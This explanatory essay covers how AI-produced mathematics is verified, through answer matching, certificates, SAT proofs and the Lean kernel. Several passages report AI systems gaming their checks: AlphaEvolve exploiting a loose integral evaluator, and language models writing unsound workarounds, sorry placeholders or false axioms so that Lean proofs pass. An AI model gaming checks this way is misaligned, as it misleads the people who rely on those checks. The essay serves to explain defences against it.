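Sheng and colleagues gave 29 models 200 new problems by olympiad medallists and told the models to use rigorous steps. One model grader checked the final answer, and four others each looked for one kind of fault in the reasoning: generalizing from a few examples, leaving logical gaps, using rough approximations, or miscalculating. On average, the models answered 43.0% of the problems correctly, but only 5.0% of solutions had both a right answer and reasoning that passed all four checks. So about one right answer in nine came with acceptable reasoning. Grok 3 mini had the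 most right answers, 71.5%, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed all five checks.

Model graders produced these figures, so some of the difference could come from grading mistakes. The least accurate grader, which checked calculations, agreed with people on only 71% of a labelled sample. But it found fault with fewer than 7% of the solutions, so its mistakes can't explain much of the difference. Most of the failures came from logical gaps. The grader that checked for these found them in 85% of solutions and agreed with people 96% of the time.

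The size of the gap depends on the model, and these models date from 2025 or earlier. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, gave the right answer to 37.0% of the problems and passed every check on 21.0%, which is more than half of the problems it answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra passed seven of the ten research problems in First Proof, which suggests that current systems write much better proofs, so we can't assume that eight in nine of their right answers still rest on bad reasoning. But a matcher can't measure how far the gap has closed, because it gives the same result whether the reasoning is good or bad.

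Measuring the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning in newer models requires a grader that notices bad steps. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) examines a type of score that counts a solution only if the answer is right and a model grader also accepts the reasoning. The researchers tested graders by changing a number in the middle of solutions. Two graders, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, accepted the altered and unaltered solutions at rates within one percentage point of each other. If the gap measured with such a grader is small, the reasoning may have improved, or the grader may have missed the errors.

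A model can also give the right answer because it memorized it in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a test that gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular benchmark, and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. The Qwen model's training data very likely included many of the problems, so its right answers on that benchmark are weaker evidence that it can solve new ones.

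### When a matching answer is good evidence

How much a right answer shows depends partly on how easily a model could have guessed it. Some IneqMath questions ask which of six options describes the relation between two expressions. Random guessing is right one time in six, and always choosing the most common option is right 26% of the time. But if the answer is a particular 12-digit number, a model that gives it has almost certainly either found a method that works for this problem or seen the answer before. FrontierMath guards against the second possibility by keeping nearly all of its problems private.

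Answer matching is a good way to measure progress on problems like these. It needs no expert once the reference answers are sound, and it takes so little computing power that Xin could collect 307,420 verdicts on five computing nodes without specialized AI chips. A developer can run the same test on every new version of a model and compare the results, provided the matcher and its settings stay the same. A careful developer would also read a sample of the rejected answers each time, since a new version may write its answers differently.

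This comparison requires someone to know the answer already. An open problem has no reference answer, although a claim about it may still come with a certificate, as the refutation of Euler's conjecture did.

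## Checking a witness or certificate by computation

The number 2⁶⁷ − 1 has 21 digits. To prove that it is composite, meaning that it has a divisor other than 1 and itself, someone only has to write down two factors:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Finding these factors takes far more work than multiplying them, but a reader only has to check the multiplication. As with the counterexample to Euler's conjecture, it doesn't matter who or what found the factors.

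"This number is composite" is a claim that a pair of factors exists. Mathematicians call an object that proves an existence claim a *witness*, and it is the simplest kind of certificate. As the polynomial n² + n + 41 showed, a list of examples can't prove a "for all" claim. A program must check every case, or someone must supply a certificate that covers them all.

The factorization doesn't prove the "for all" claim that both factors are prime. For example, the product 2 × 6 proves that 12 is composite, although 6 isn't prime. To show that 193,707,721 is prime, a program can try every possible divisor up to its square root, about 13,918. For the larger factor, the limit is about 872,833, which is still easy for a computer. But a 100-digit number could need about 10⁵⁰ divisions, more than any computer could finish.

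### A certificate that a number is prime

In 1975 Vaughan Pratt described a short certificate that avoids this search. To certify that n is prime, someone supplies a number a and the prime factors of n − 1. The checker computes powers of a, keeping only the remainder after division by n. The remainder must be 1 when the exponent is n − 1, and must not be 1 when the exponent is (n − 1)/q, for each prime factor q of n − 1.

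For n = 41, n − 1 = 40 = 2³ × 5, which has prime factors 2 and 5. With a = 6, 6⁴⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 41, 6²⁰ leaves 40, and 6⁸ leaves 10. So 41 is prime.

The tests work because they ensure that the first n − 1 powers of a leave n − 1 different remainders. If an earlier power left remainder 1, the smallest such exponent would divide n − 1, and then one of the powers with exponent (n − 1)/q would also leave 1, which the tests rule out. Since there are only n − 1 remainders other than 0, the powers produce every number from 1 to n − 1. None of these shares a factor greater than 1 with n, so n is prime.

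For the smaller factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1, the certificate starts from the factorization 193,707,720 = 2³ × 3³ × 5 × 67 × 2,677, so the checker computes six powers. It must also confirm that 67 and 2,677 are prime. Large primes in such a factorization each need a smaller certificate of the same kind, but the whole certificate stays short. Whoever supplies the certificate has already done the hard part, which is factoring n − 1.

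### Constructions scored by a program

AI systems have recently found many witnesses for a problem about spheres. The *kissing number* of a dimension is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. One witness is the set of 12 points with two coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and the third equal to 0, such as (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). Each point gives the direction of one sphere from the centre.

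Two spheres don't overlap if the angle between their directions is at least 60°. A program can test this by multiplying the matching coordinates of the two points and adding the results, which gives their *inner product*. For these points it must be at most 1, and all 66 pairs meet that condition. No configuration can show that 13 spheres are impossible. Newton and Gregory discussed that question in 1694, and the proof came more than two centuries later, according to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

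In 2025 Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound on the kissing number in dimension 11 from 592 to 593. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite search programs. Each program searches for a good construction for a fixed time, an *evaluator* scores the best one found, and the model then rewrites the higher-scoring programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the evaluator for this problem. It measured the distance between the centres of every two spheres of radius 1 and added a penalty equal to any shortfall below 2, so a distance of 1.9 added 0.1. This guides a search better than a pass or fail result because it measures how close a failed attempt came.

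A total penalty of zero would mean a valid configuration. But the evaluator used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits, so the search often couldn't reach exactly zero. Once the penalty was below about 10⁻²⁰, the researchers could use a simple mathematical argument to turn the approximate configuration into an exact one. They needed this argument to prove the bound because a small nonzero penalty doesn't guarantee that a valid configuration exists.

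The bound in dimension 11 has since risen to 604 through EinsteinArena, a public platform where AI agents share their attempts at open problems. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, report that one agent working on 594 spheres reduced the penalty from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰, which is still not zero. Most of the inner products were very close to whole numbers, so the agent rounded them and obtained a configuration that a program could confirm exactly. The platform also needed a stronger verifier, because the difference between a valid and an invalid configuration could be too small to detect with standard floating-point numbers, which have about 16 digits. The new version works to 80 digits.

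Using whole numbers throughout removes the rounding problem. Lin (2026), in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32–35 and 37–39*, gives configurations for seven dimensions, including one of 352,320 spheres in dimension 32. A program writes every point in whole numbers and tests every pair x, y for

⟨x, y⟩ ≤ 0 or 4⟨x, y⟩² ≤ |x|² |y|²,

where ⟨x, y⟩ is the inner product of the two points and |x|² is the inner product of x with itself. This is the 60° condition with both sides squared, which leaves no square roots to round. For (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) the second inequality becomes 4 ≤ 4, so those two spheres just touch. Dimension 32 has about 62 billion pairs and dimension 39 has 296 billion. The searches took about a day and a half on four servers and a laptop, while the checks for all seven dimensions take about five minutes on a laptop.

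### Rounding errors and interval arithmetic

A check can't always use exact whole numbers, and floating-point errors can be hard to notice. In the standard 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the format can't represent 10¹⁶ + 1 and the computer rounds it to 10¹⁶. A test that depends on the difference can then give the wrong result without warning.

*Interval arithmetic* keeps track of rounding by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound, and always rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. With two decimals, √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42, and √3 lies between 1.73 and 1.74, so √2 + √3 lies between 3.14 and 3.16. This proves that the sum is greater than 3.1, but leaves open whether it is greater than 3.15. The program must then report that the result is undecided, or try again with more digits. With three decimals, the bounds become 3.146 and 3.148, which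 proves that the sum is less than 3.15.

Yang and colleagues used interval arithmetic in dimension 25. Their AI system, Qiushi Engine, moved a layer of 552 points to make room for one more, which raised the bound from 197,579 to 197,580. Interval arithmetic can confirm that two spheres have a gap between them if the gap is larger than the rounding error. It generally can't confirm that they touch exactly, because an interval around the right distance also contains slightly smaller distances, at which the spheres would overlap. A proof may therefore need exact arithmetic for the spheres that touch and interval arithmetic for the rest.

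Leaving a little room in the construction can also help. The checker in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) allows no overlap at all between circles and shrinks them slightly to remove the effects of rounding.

### When the evaluator is too loose

A search that tries millions of candidates is likely to find any gap between what the evaluator tests and what the claim requires. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. The function (x − 0.50)(x − 0.51) passes because it is zero at 0.50 and 0.51 and positive at the other 99 points, but at x = 0.505 it equals −0.000025. A finer grid would catch this function but miss one with a narrower dip.

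Georgiev and colleagues met this problem in the first task they gave AlphaEvolve. The score depended on integrals, which the evaluator estimated numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular one for which the estimate was badly wrong. The scores were impossibly high, so the researchers could tell the functions weren't real solutions, but a false score just above the previous record would have been much harder to spot. They write that they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed size, whose integrals a program can compute as finite sums.

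Interval arithmetic would fix the evaluator in the first example, because it can test a whole range of x at once. For x between 0.50 and 0.51, the first factor lies between 0 and 0.01 and the second between −0.01 and 0, so the product lies between −0.0001 and 0. The evaluator can't confirm that the function is nonnegative there, so it doesn't pass the function.

### Certificates for "for all" claims

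Some "for all" claims have certificates that are as easy to check as a factorization. The expression x² − 4x + 5 is positive for every real number x because

x² − 4x + 5 = (x − 2)² + 1,

and a square is never negative. A reader only has to expand the right-hand side, although the claim covers infinitely many values. *New upper bounds for average kissing numbers* (2026) uses polynomial certificates on a much larger scale to limit the average number of contacts per ball in a packing. It supplies exact certificates for every dimension from 3 to 30. Claude models helped write the programs that searched for the polynomials, rounded them to exact values and verified them.

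A construction that passes many tests has no such certificate. AlphaEvolve can look for a rule that works at every size of a problem, but the evaluator scores the rule only on a range of sizes. Georgiev and colleagues used this approach to find small *Kakeya sets*, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a rule for grids whose side is a prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The tests covered only some of these primes, but a second AI system, Deep Think, wrote a proof for all of them, and a third, AlphaProof, formalized it in Lean. In four dimensions, the argument was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) says that mathematicians still have to make the step from a finite set of tests to a general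 theorem.

### Certificates from SAT solvers

If a "for all" claim covers a finite but enormous number of cases, a *SAT solver* can sometimes settle it. This program takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that satisfy all of them.

A famous example concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². The problem is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, and a suitable colouring is a witness. It is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825, but a program can't show this by trying every colouring, because there are 2⁷⁸²⁵ of them, a number with 2,356 digits.

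*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) shows that the translation into conditions is short. Each number gets a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple gives two conditions, called *clauses*. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one red number and the other at least one blue number. If the solver finds a colouring, anyone can check it against the clauses. If it answers "unsatisfiable", meaning no colouring works, it needs to supply a certificate.

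Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example of such a certificate. The problem has two variables and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each line of the certificate adds a clause that follows from the earlier ones and lists the clauses that the checker should use.

| Line | New clause | Clauses to use | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
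| 5 | x | 1, 2 | Assumes x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true, which breaks clause 2. So x must be true. |
| 6 | the empty clause | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 makes x true, and clause 3 then makes y true, which breaks clause 4. |

The empty clause has no options in it, so nothing can satisfy it. If the checker confirms that the empty clause follows from the original clauses, then the original clauses have no solution. The check requires no search and doesn't depend on how the solver worked. Real certificates also contain lines that delete clauses no longer needed, and lines that add a clause that doesn't follow from the earlier ones but leaves at least one solution if there was one before.

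The lists of clauses to use are called hints. Certificates in an older format, DRAT, don't have them, so the checker must search for the right clauses. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced a format with hints, LRAT, and divided the work between two programs. A fast, unverified tool adds the hints, and a slower, formally verified checker decides whether to accept the result. Philipp's LRAT checker, which AI agents wrote, comes with a proof that if it accepts a certificate, the input file contains a well-formed list of clauses with no solution.

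The proof about Pythagorean triples showed how large these certificates can get. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, ran a solver on 800 processor cores for about two days and produced a DRAT proof of almost 200 terabytes. They published a 68-gigabyte file from which others could reconstruct it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, from later that year, describes generating the proof again, adding hints and running a formally verified checker on it. The proof splits the problem into a million cases. Confirming that the cases cover every possibility took 12 minutes, and checking them all took about 2,600 days of processor time.

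The second check also protects against bugs in the tool that adds the hints, because the verified checker won't accept an invalid proof even if a hint is wrong. At worst, it will reject a valid one. The tool was a modified version of drat-trim, and Philipp has since found soundness bugs in drat-trim and two other proof checkers.

Proofs that run to hundreds of terabytes no longer always have to be stored. *Happy Ending* (2024) proves that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. The solver sent each part of its proof straight to a verified checker, which checked it while the solver was still running.

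### Testing an identity at random points

Some checks are faster but have a small, known chance of error. Suppose a model generates the claim that two long formulas in several variables are always equal. Expanding them might produce millions of terms, so a program can instead pick random values for the variables and calculate both sides. If the results differ, the claim is false and the chosen values are a witness. If the results agree, either the formulas are always equal or the program happened to pick values at which two different formulas give the same result.

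The *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* limits how often such a coincidence can occur. Suppose the difference between the two formulas is a polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere. If the program draws each value independently from a set S, with every member equally likely, the difference is zero with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of values in the set. For degree 10 and a million possible values, the chance that a false identity passes one trial is at most

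10 / 1,000,000 = 1 / 100,000.

A polynomial of degree 10 in a single variable has at most 10 roots, so at most 10 of the million values can give a false pass. A second independent trial lowers the chance of a false pass to at most one in 10 billion.

These figures hold only if the points are random and the arithmetic is exact. A program that always tested the integers from 1 to 10 would accept the false claim that (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 10) is always zero. Repeated attempts also raise the risk of accepting a false identity, as they do with model graders. If a model submits 100,000 false identities and each gets one trial, up to one will pass on average.

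### What a reader still has to trust

A program checks the problem as someone encoded it, and different encoding mistakes can undermine different claims. Suppose the programmer forgot the clauses for one Pythagorean triple. A proof that no colouring exists would still hold, because the missing clauses could only have made colouring harder. But a colouring that satisfied the remaining clauses might give all three numbers in that triple the same colour. If the programmer instead added a clause that doesn't belong, any colouring that satisfied all the clauses would still be valid, but a proof that no colouring exists might be wrong.

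A verified checker can't detect either mistake. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* therefore adds the condition "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct". *Happy Ending* separately checks the shortcuts used to simplify the problem and confirms that its cases cover everything. Some certificates also contain lines that the checker accepts without deriving them. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) calls these "trusted" additions, and a reader needs a separate reason to believe them.

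The checking program can be wrong too, especially if the same AI system wrote both the search and the check. One system wrote both for *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026), and the paper's author, Lin, checked the verification code and the certificates. Lin also published the configurations and the checking programs, so a sceptical reader can write a new checker. Even a formally verified checker may have unverified parts. When Philipp tested one by swapping its exit commands, the altered program still passed verification but printed "verified" every time it rejected a certificate. A later version extends the proof to cover that step.

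Exact arithmetic can also fail if the numbers are too large for the space reserved for them. In dimension 38, some of Lin's coordinates are around 10¹⁷, and the product of two such numbers doesn't fit in a standard 64-bit integer. Many programs would keep only the last 64 bits and continue with the wrong number, so Lin used 128-bit integers for those products. Running the test inside a proof assistant can remove the need for a one-off program and its number format, but someone still has to read the encoding.

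## What a proof assistant checks, step by step

Most theorems have no certificate as short as a pair of factors. But an author can spell out any proof until each step is about as easy to check as a multiplication, and a proof assistant checks proofs in that form. Lean's official tutorial proves that the sum of two even numbers is even, and this proof is short enough to follow all the way to the kernel.

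The usual proof that the sum of two even numbers is even takes one line. If m and n are even, then m = 2j and n = 2k for some whole numbers j and k, so m + n = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k), which is even.

### The statement and the short proof

Lean first needs a definition of "even":

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
```

`Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ∃ means "there exists". So n is even if some natural number k satisfies n = 2k. `Prop` marks `IsEven n` as a statement rather than a number. The theorem and its proof can then look like this:

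```
theorem even_add (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨j, hj⟩, ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

In a Lean theorem, the statement comes before `:=` and the proof comes after it, so the first two lines here are the formal statement. The statement is that for any natural numbers m and n, given a proof `hm` that m is even and a proof `hn` that n is even, m + n is even.

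The other two lines are the proof. The `match` line unpacks the two assumptions. From `hm` it gets a number j and a proof `hj` that m = 2j, and from `hn` a number k and a proof `hk` that n = 2k. The last line offers j + k as the number whose double is m + n. It still has to show that m + n = 2(j + k), and it leaves this to the tactic `rw`, which rewrites the equation using the facts in square brackets:

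| Fact used | Equation afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | m + n = 2(j + k) |
| `hj` | 2j + n = 2(j + k) |
| `hk` | 2j + 2k = 2(j + k) |
| `Nat.mul_add`, a library theorem for multiplying out brackets | 2j + 2k = 2j + 2k |

Both sides are now the same, so the tactic is finished.

### Statements as types

Every object in Lean has a *type*, the kind of thing it is. The number 3 has type `Nat`, which Lean users write as `3 : Nat`. Many programming languages use types to catch mistakes such as adding a number to a piece of text. Lean also treats each statement as a type, and the members of that type are the statement's proofs. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, explain that to prove a statement P, someone constructs a term t of type P, written

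t : P.

A *term* is an expression in Lean's language, and a *proof term* is a term whose type is a statement. "t proves P" therefore means "t has type P", so a program that can work out types can also check proofs.

The logical words in a statement determine what its proof looks like:

| Statement | The basic way to prove it |
|---|---|
| If P, then Q | A function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q |
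| P and Q | A pair: a proof of P and a proof of Q |
| For every number n, P(n) | A function that takes any n and returns a proof of P(n) |
| There is a number k with P(k) | A pair: a number k and a proof of P(k) |

In the last row, the witness 7, together with a proof that 14 = 2 × 7, is a term of type `IsEven 14`. `IsEven 7` is also a type, but it has no terms, because no natural number doubled gives 7.

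The theorem `even_add` is a function. Given the numbers 14 and 6 and proofs that both are even, it returns a proof that 20 is even. It works for any two numbers that come with such proofs, which is how one finite term can cover infinitely many cases.

### The complete proof term

The kernel never sees the tactic `rw`. Lean has another component, the *elaborator*, that translates what the user typed into the kernel's language. It runs the tactic and keeps the term that the tactic produces. Written by hand, and without some details that Lean fills in, a complete proof term for the theorem is:

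```
fun (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) =>
  Exists.elim hm (fun (j : Nat) (hj : m = 2 * j) =>
    Exists.elim hn (fun (k : Nat) (hk : n = 2 * k) =>
      Exists.intro (j + k)
        (Eq.trans (congr (congrArg Nat.add hj) hk)
                  (Eq.symm (Nat.mul_add 2 j k)))))
```

The word `fun` introduces a function. `Exists.elim` unpacks an existence statement, and `Exists.intro` builds one from a number and a proof. `congr` and `congrArg` replace equals by equals inside an expression, `Eq.symm` turns a = b into b = a, and `Eq.trans` joins a = b and b = c into a = c. The term that Lean generates from the short proof is longer and uses some other rules, but it proves the same statement.

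### What the kernel does with the term

The kernel receives this term together with the formal statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, describes the central step, in which the kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the claimed type. The kernel works out the type by starting with the smallest parts of the term and building up.

| Part of the term | Its type |
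|---|---|
| `hj` | m = 2j |
| `hk` | n = 2k |
| `congr (congrArg Nat.add hj) hk` | m + n = 2j + 2k |
| `Nat.mul_add 2 j k` | 2(j + k) = 2j + 2k |
| `Eq.symm` applied to that | 2j + 2k = 2(j + k) |
| `Eq.trans` applied to both equations | m + n = 2(j + k) |
| `Exists.intro (j + k)` applied to that | some number doubled gives m + n |
| The whole term | for all m and n, if m is even and n is even, then m + n is even |

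The last row matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem and stores it under its name. The kernel checked `Nat.mul_add` earlier, so here it only looks up that theorem's type.

Most of these steps use the same rule. Whenever a term applies a function to an argument, the kernel works out the type the function requires and the type the argument has, and compares them. For example, once `Eq.trans` has a proof that m + n = 2j + 2k, it requires a proof of an equation whose left side is 2j + 2k. The next argument is such a proof, so the step passes.

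If a language model had written `j * k` instead of `j + k` after `Exists.intro`, the function would require a proof that m + n = 2(j × k), but the term would still supply a proof that m + n = 2(j + k). Because the types don't match, the kernel would reject the term without searching for a counterexample or using any facts about even numbers. It would also reject the term if `Eq.symm` were left out, since the second equation would start with the wrong expression.

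The kernel can match two types even when they are written differently. It can replace a name by its definition, so it treats `IsEven (m + n)` and "some number doubled gives m + n" as the same statement. It can also calculate. The equation 2 + 3 = 5 can be proved with the single word `rfl`, because both sides compute to 5. Two expressions that match in this way are *definitionally equal*. When j and k are unknown, calculation doesn't reduce 2(j + k) and 2j + 2k to the same expression, so they are not definitionally equal, and the proof has to cite `Nat.mul_add`.

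A proof of a famous conjecture goes through the same procedure, with far more terms.

### Why nobody has to trust the author

It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof term, just as it didn't matter for the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1. *Type Checking in Lean 4* connects this with the *de Bruijn criterion*, which a proof assistant meets if it produces its proofs in a small core language. A reader can then ignore any bugs in the search for a proof and rely on a small program that checks the result. SAT solvers and their certificate checkers divide the work the same way.

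The division matters more as AI systems write more of the proofs. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes a colleague, Lukas Liehr, who had never used Lean before March 2026 and had produced several million lines of it by November. Nobody is going to read all those lines, but Freer and Subramanian put Lean's main kernel at about 8,000 lines, which is short enough for people to study closely, and many have. Taylor found that about ten hours of classes taught him enough Lean to check that the AI formalizations of his papers were correct.

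A proof-search tool can produce valid Lean proofs even if the kernel would reject part of the tool's own code. Aesop, for example, relies on a definition that the kernel would reject. Its developers marked the definition as unsafe, and Lean doesn't allow unsafe definitions inside proofs. The kernel checks the proof terms that Aesop finds just as it checks any others.

The tactics in a Lean file are programs that can do anything on the computer that runs them, including adding a theorem to Lean's records without a kernel check. Lean's manual therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. A proof can belong there even if the model didn't intend to deceive, because, as Freer and Subramanian point out, a language model will find workarounds that get its code to compile, even unsound ones. Readers can accept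 a proof without trusting its author only if the final check runs where the author's code can't interfere with it.

### What acceptance guarantees

The guarantee that comes with a formal proof is this:

*If the checker is correct and the axioms are consistent, the formal statement follows from the axioms.*

A correct checker is enough to ensure that the statement follows from the axioms. But this result is only worth having if the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them, because every statement and its negation follow from inconsistent axioms.

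The guarantee is about a formal statement and a set of axioms. To conclude that the original claim is true, a reader needs four conditions to hold:

| Condition | How it could fail for the even-number theorem | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| The checker is correct | The kernel has a bug and accepts a term of the wrong type | Run an independent checker |
| The axioms are acceptable | The proof relies on an added axiom that every number is even | Read the axiom report |
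| The formal statement is faithful | The definition has `n = k` where it should have `n = 2 * k`, so every number counts as even | Read the statement and its definitions |
| The check was run on this statement | The file that passed proves only the case m = n | Repeat the check with a trusted copy of the statement |

All of these failures are plausible. For instance, Lean (2026) lists three soundness bugs that AI-driven testing found and Lean's developers fixed in version 4.34.0 in September. Even a perfect checker would accept a faulty definition, like the one that made "prime" mean "odd".

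The last condition is easy to overlook. The author may have changed the statement after the last successful check, or the file may contain two theorems with similar names. A debugging option can also turn off the kernel check. For high-risk cases, Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator. The reader writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code from reaching the rest of the computer. Then, outside the sandbox, it checks the proof again and confirms that the proved theorem matches the reader's statement.

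### Axioms and the axiom report

In Lean, an axiom is a term that someone declares to have a given type without constructing it. Freer and Subramanian explain the three standard axioms in their notes.

*Propositional extensionality*, or `propext`, makes two statements equal if each implies the other. For example, "n is even" and "n + 2 is even" imply each other, so a proof can replace one with the other anywhere.

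*Quotient soundness* (`Quot.sound`) lets mathematicians treat different objects as the same. For example, a pair of natural numbers (a, b) can stand for the integer a − b, so (3, 5) and (4, 6) both stand for −2. Once someone declares such pairs equivalent, this axiom makes them equal. Mathlib uses the same method to construct the rational and real numbers.

The axiom of *choice*, called `Classical.choice` in Lean, produces a member of any type that has at least one, without specifying which. With it, a Lean proof can show that something exists without constructing an example, as mathematicians often do on paper.

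To see which axioms a proof relies on, a user types `#print axioms` followed by the name of the theorem. The resulting list, called the axiom report, includes the axioms used by the theorem and by every other theorem it depends on.

| Entry in the report | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `propext`, `Quot.sound`, `Classical.choice` | Lean's standard axioms |
| `sorryAx` | The proof, or something it depends on, is incomplete |
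| `Lean.trustCompiler` | The proof relies on compiled computation (versions up to 4.28) |
| A name that contains `_native` | The proof relies on the result of one compiled computation (since version 4.29) |
| Anything else | Someone added an axiom |

A report on `even_add` should contain nothing outside the first row. Some theorems need no axioms at all.

The entry `sorryAx` comes from the placeholder `sorry`. An author can write `sorry` where a proof should be, and Lean will issue a warning but continue as if the proof were there. This is useful for planning a long proof, since the author can check that the main theorem follows from several lemmas before proving any of them. But Lean also allows `sorry` in place of a proof of a false statement, so `theorem seven_even : IsEven 7 := sorry` produces only the warning.

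The warning appears where the `sorry` is, which may be in another file. If theorem B uses lemma A, and the proof of A is `sorry`, the editor still puts a double blue check mark next to B, but the axiom report for B includes `sorryAx`. A single `sorry` can also stand for most of the difficulty of a proof. In 2025, a polyhedron called the Noperthedron disproved the conjecture that every convex polyhedron can have a hole cut through it that lets a copy of itself pass. Freer and Subramanian reported in March 2026 that the Lean proof of this result had one `sorry` left, which stood for a computation over about 18.7 million regions.

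As with the one-line "proof" about n² + n + 41, an author can also add a false axiom:

```
axiom all_even : ∀ n : Nat, IsEven n
```

The kernel checks only that the axiom `all_even` is a well-formed statement. `all_even 7` then proves that 7 is even. But Lean can also prove that 7 isn't even, so the axioms are contradictory, and any statement, including the Riemann Hypothesis, can be proved from them in a few more words. *Axioms*, a chapter of the Lean manual, warns that false or inconsistent axioms undermine the foundations of proofs.

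An author may have a legitimate reason to add an axiom, such as to assume a published theorem that isn't in Mathlib yet and prove what follows from it. The formal proof then establishes the new result, provided that the published theorem is right and the axiom states it correctly. The axiom report gives only the names of the axioms, and a false axiom can have a respectable name like `classical_lemma_2`, so the reader has to look up what an added axiom asserts.

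An assumption can also be part of the theorem itself. If the statement begins with "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true", `#print axioms` won't list the hypothesis, because the proof doesn't assume it as an axiom, so a reader has to read the statement to find it. The command also runs inside Lean, where a malicious file might tamper with it. A separate checker can avoid this by rejecting any proof that uses an axiom outside the standard three.

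### When a proof relies on compiled code

Some proofs contain large calculations. The tactic `decide` has the kernel do them one small step at a time, which is slow. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation into machine code and runs that, which Freer and Subramanian say can be 10,000 times faster.

A proof that uses `native_decide` depends on much more than the kernel. The reader has to trust Lean's compiler, which turns Lean code into C, and a second compiler that turns the C into machine code. Libraries can also replace a function with a faster version in the compiled code. The kernel still uses the original definition, so any difference between the two versions can lead to a false theorem. If a faster primality test wrongly returned "true" for 1681, `native_decide` could "prove" that 1681 is prime. Lean can also prove that 1681 = 41 × 41, so this mistake would make every statement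 provable.

Until version 4.28, all such proofs used a general axiom that the compiler is right, which appeared in the report as `Lean.trustCompiler`. External checkers couldn't check these proofs because they had no access to the compiler. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up*, a notice to Lean users, that from version 4.29 the tactic runs the calculation itself and, if the answer is "true", adds an axiom that states this one result. A proof with five such calculations can therefore have five extra axioms in its report, and a user can click on each name to find the tactic that added it. Guides that tell readers to look only for `Lean.trustCompiler` are out of date.

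The new axioms make it easier to see what a proof takes on trust, but the reader still has to trust the same compilers. The risk depends on who wrote the code. Lean's tactic `bv_decide` gives some problems to a SAT solver and uses compiled code to check the solver's certificate. According to the manual, such fixed, vetted uses are generally trustworthy. A calculation that an AI system wrote for one proof, with its own replacement functions, deserves much more suspicion. Mathlib doesn't allow `native_decide`.

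### Why every consistency proof is relative

Even if the kernel follows Lean's rules perfectly and a proof uses only the standard axioms, the rules and axioms could contain a contradiction. The best evidence that they don't is a result Mario Carneiro proved in 2019. He interpreted Lean's logic in set theory, where each type becomes a set and each term becomes a member of its type's set. Lean's statement `False` can be proved only if the logic is contradictory. In Carneiro's interpretation, `False` becomes the empty set, so a proof of it would be a member of a set with no members. Lean's logic is therefore consistent if the set theory is.

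The set theory is ZFC, the standard axioms for most of mathematics, together with infinitely many *strongly inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones can't reach them. Every type in Lean belongs to another type. `Nat` belongs to `Type 0`, which belongs to `Type 1`, and so on without end, since a single type of all types would lead to a paradox. The interpretation needs the cardinals to provide a huge set for each level, although any one proof uses only finitely many levels.

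If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) explains that the existence of such a cardinal implies that ZFC is consistent, so if ZFC proved that one exists, it would also prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out, because it shows that no consistent system can prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program could list its axioms.

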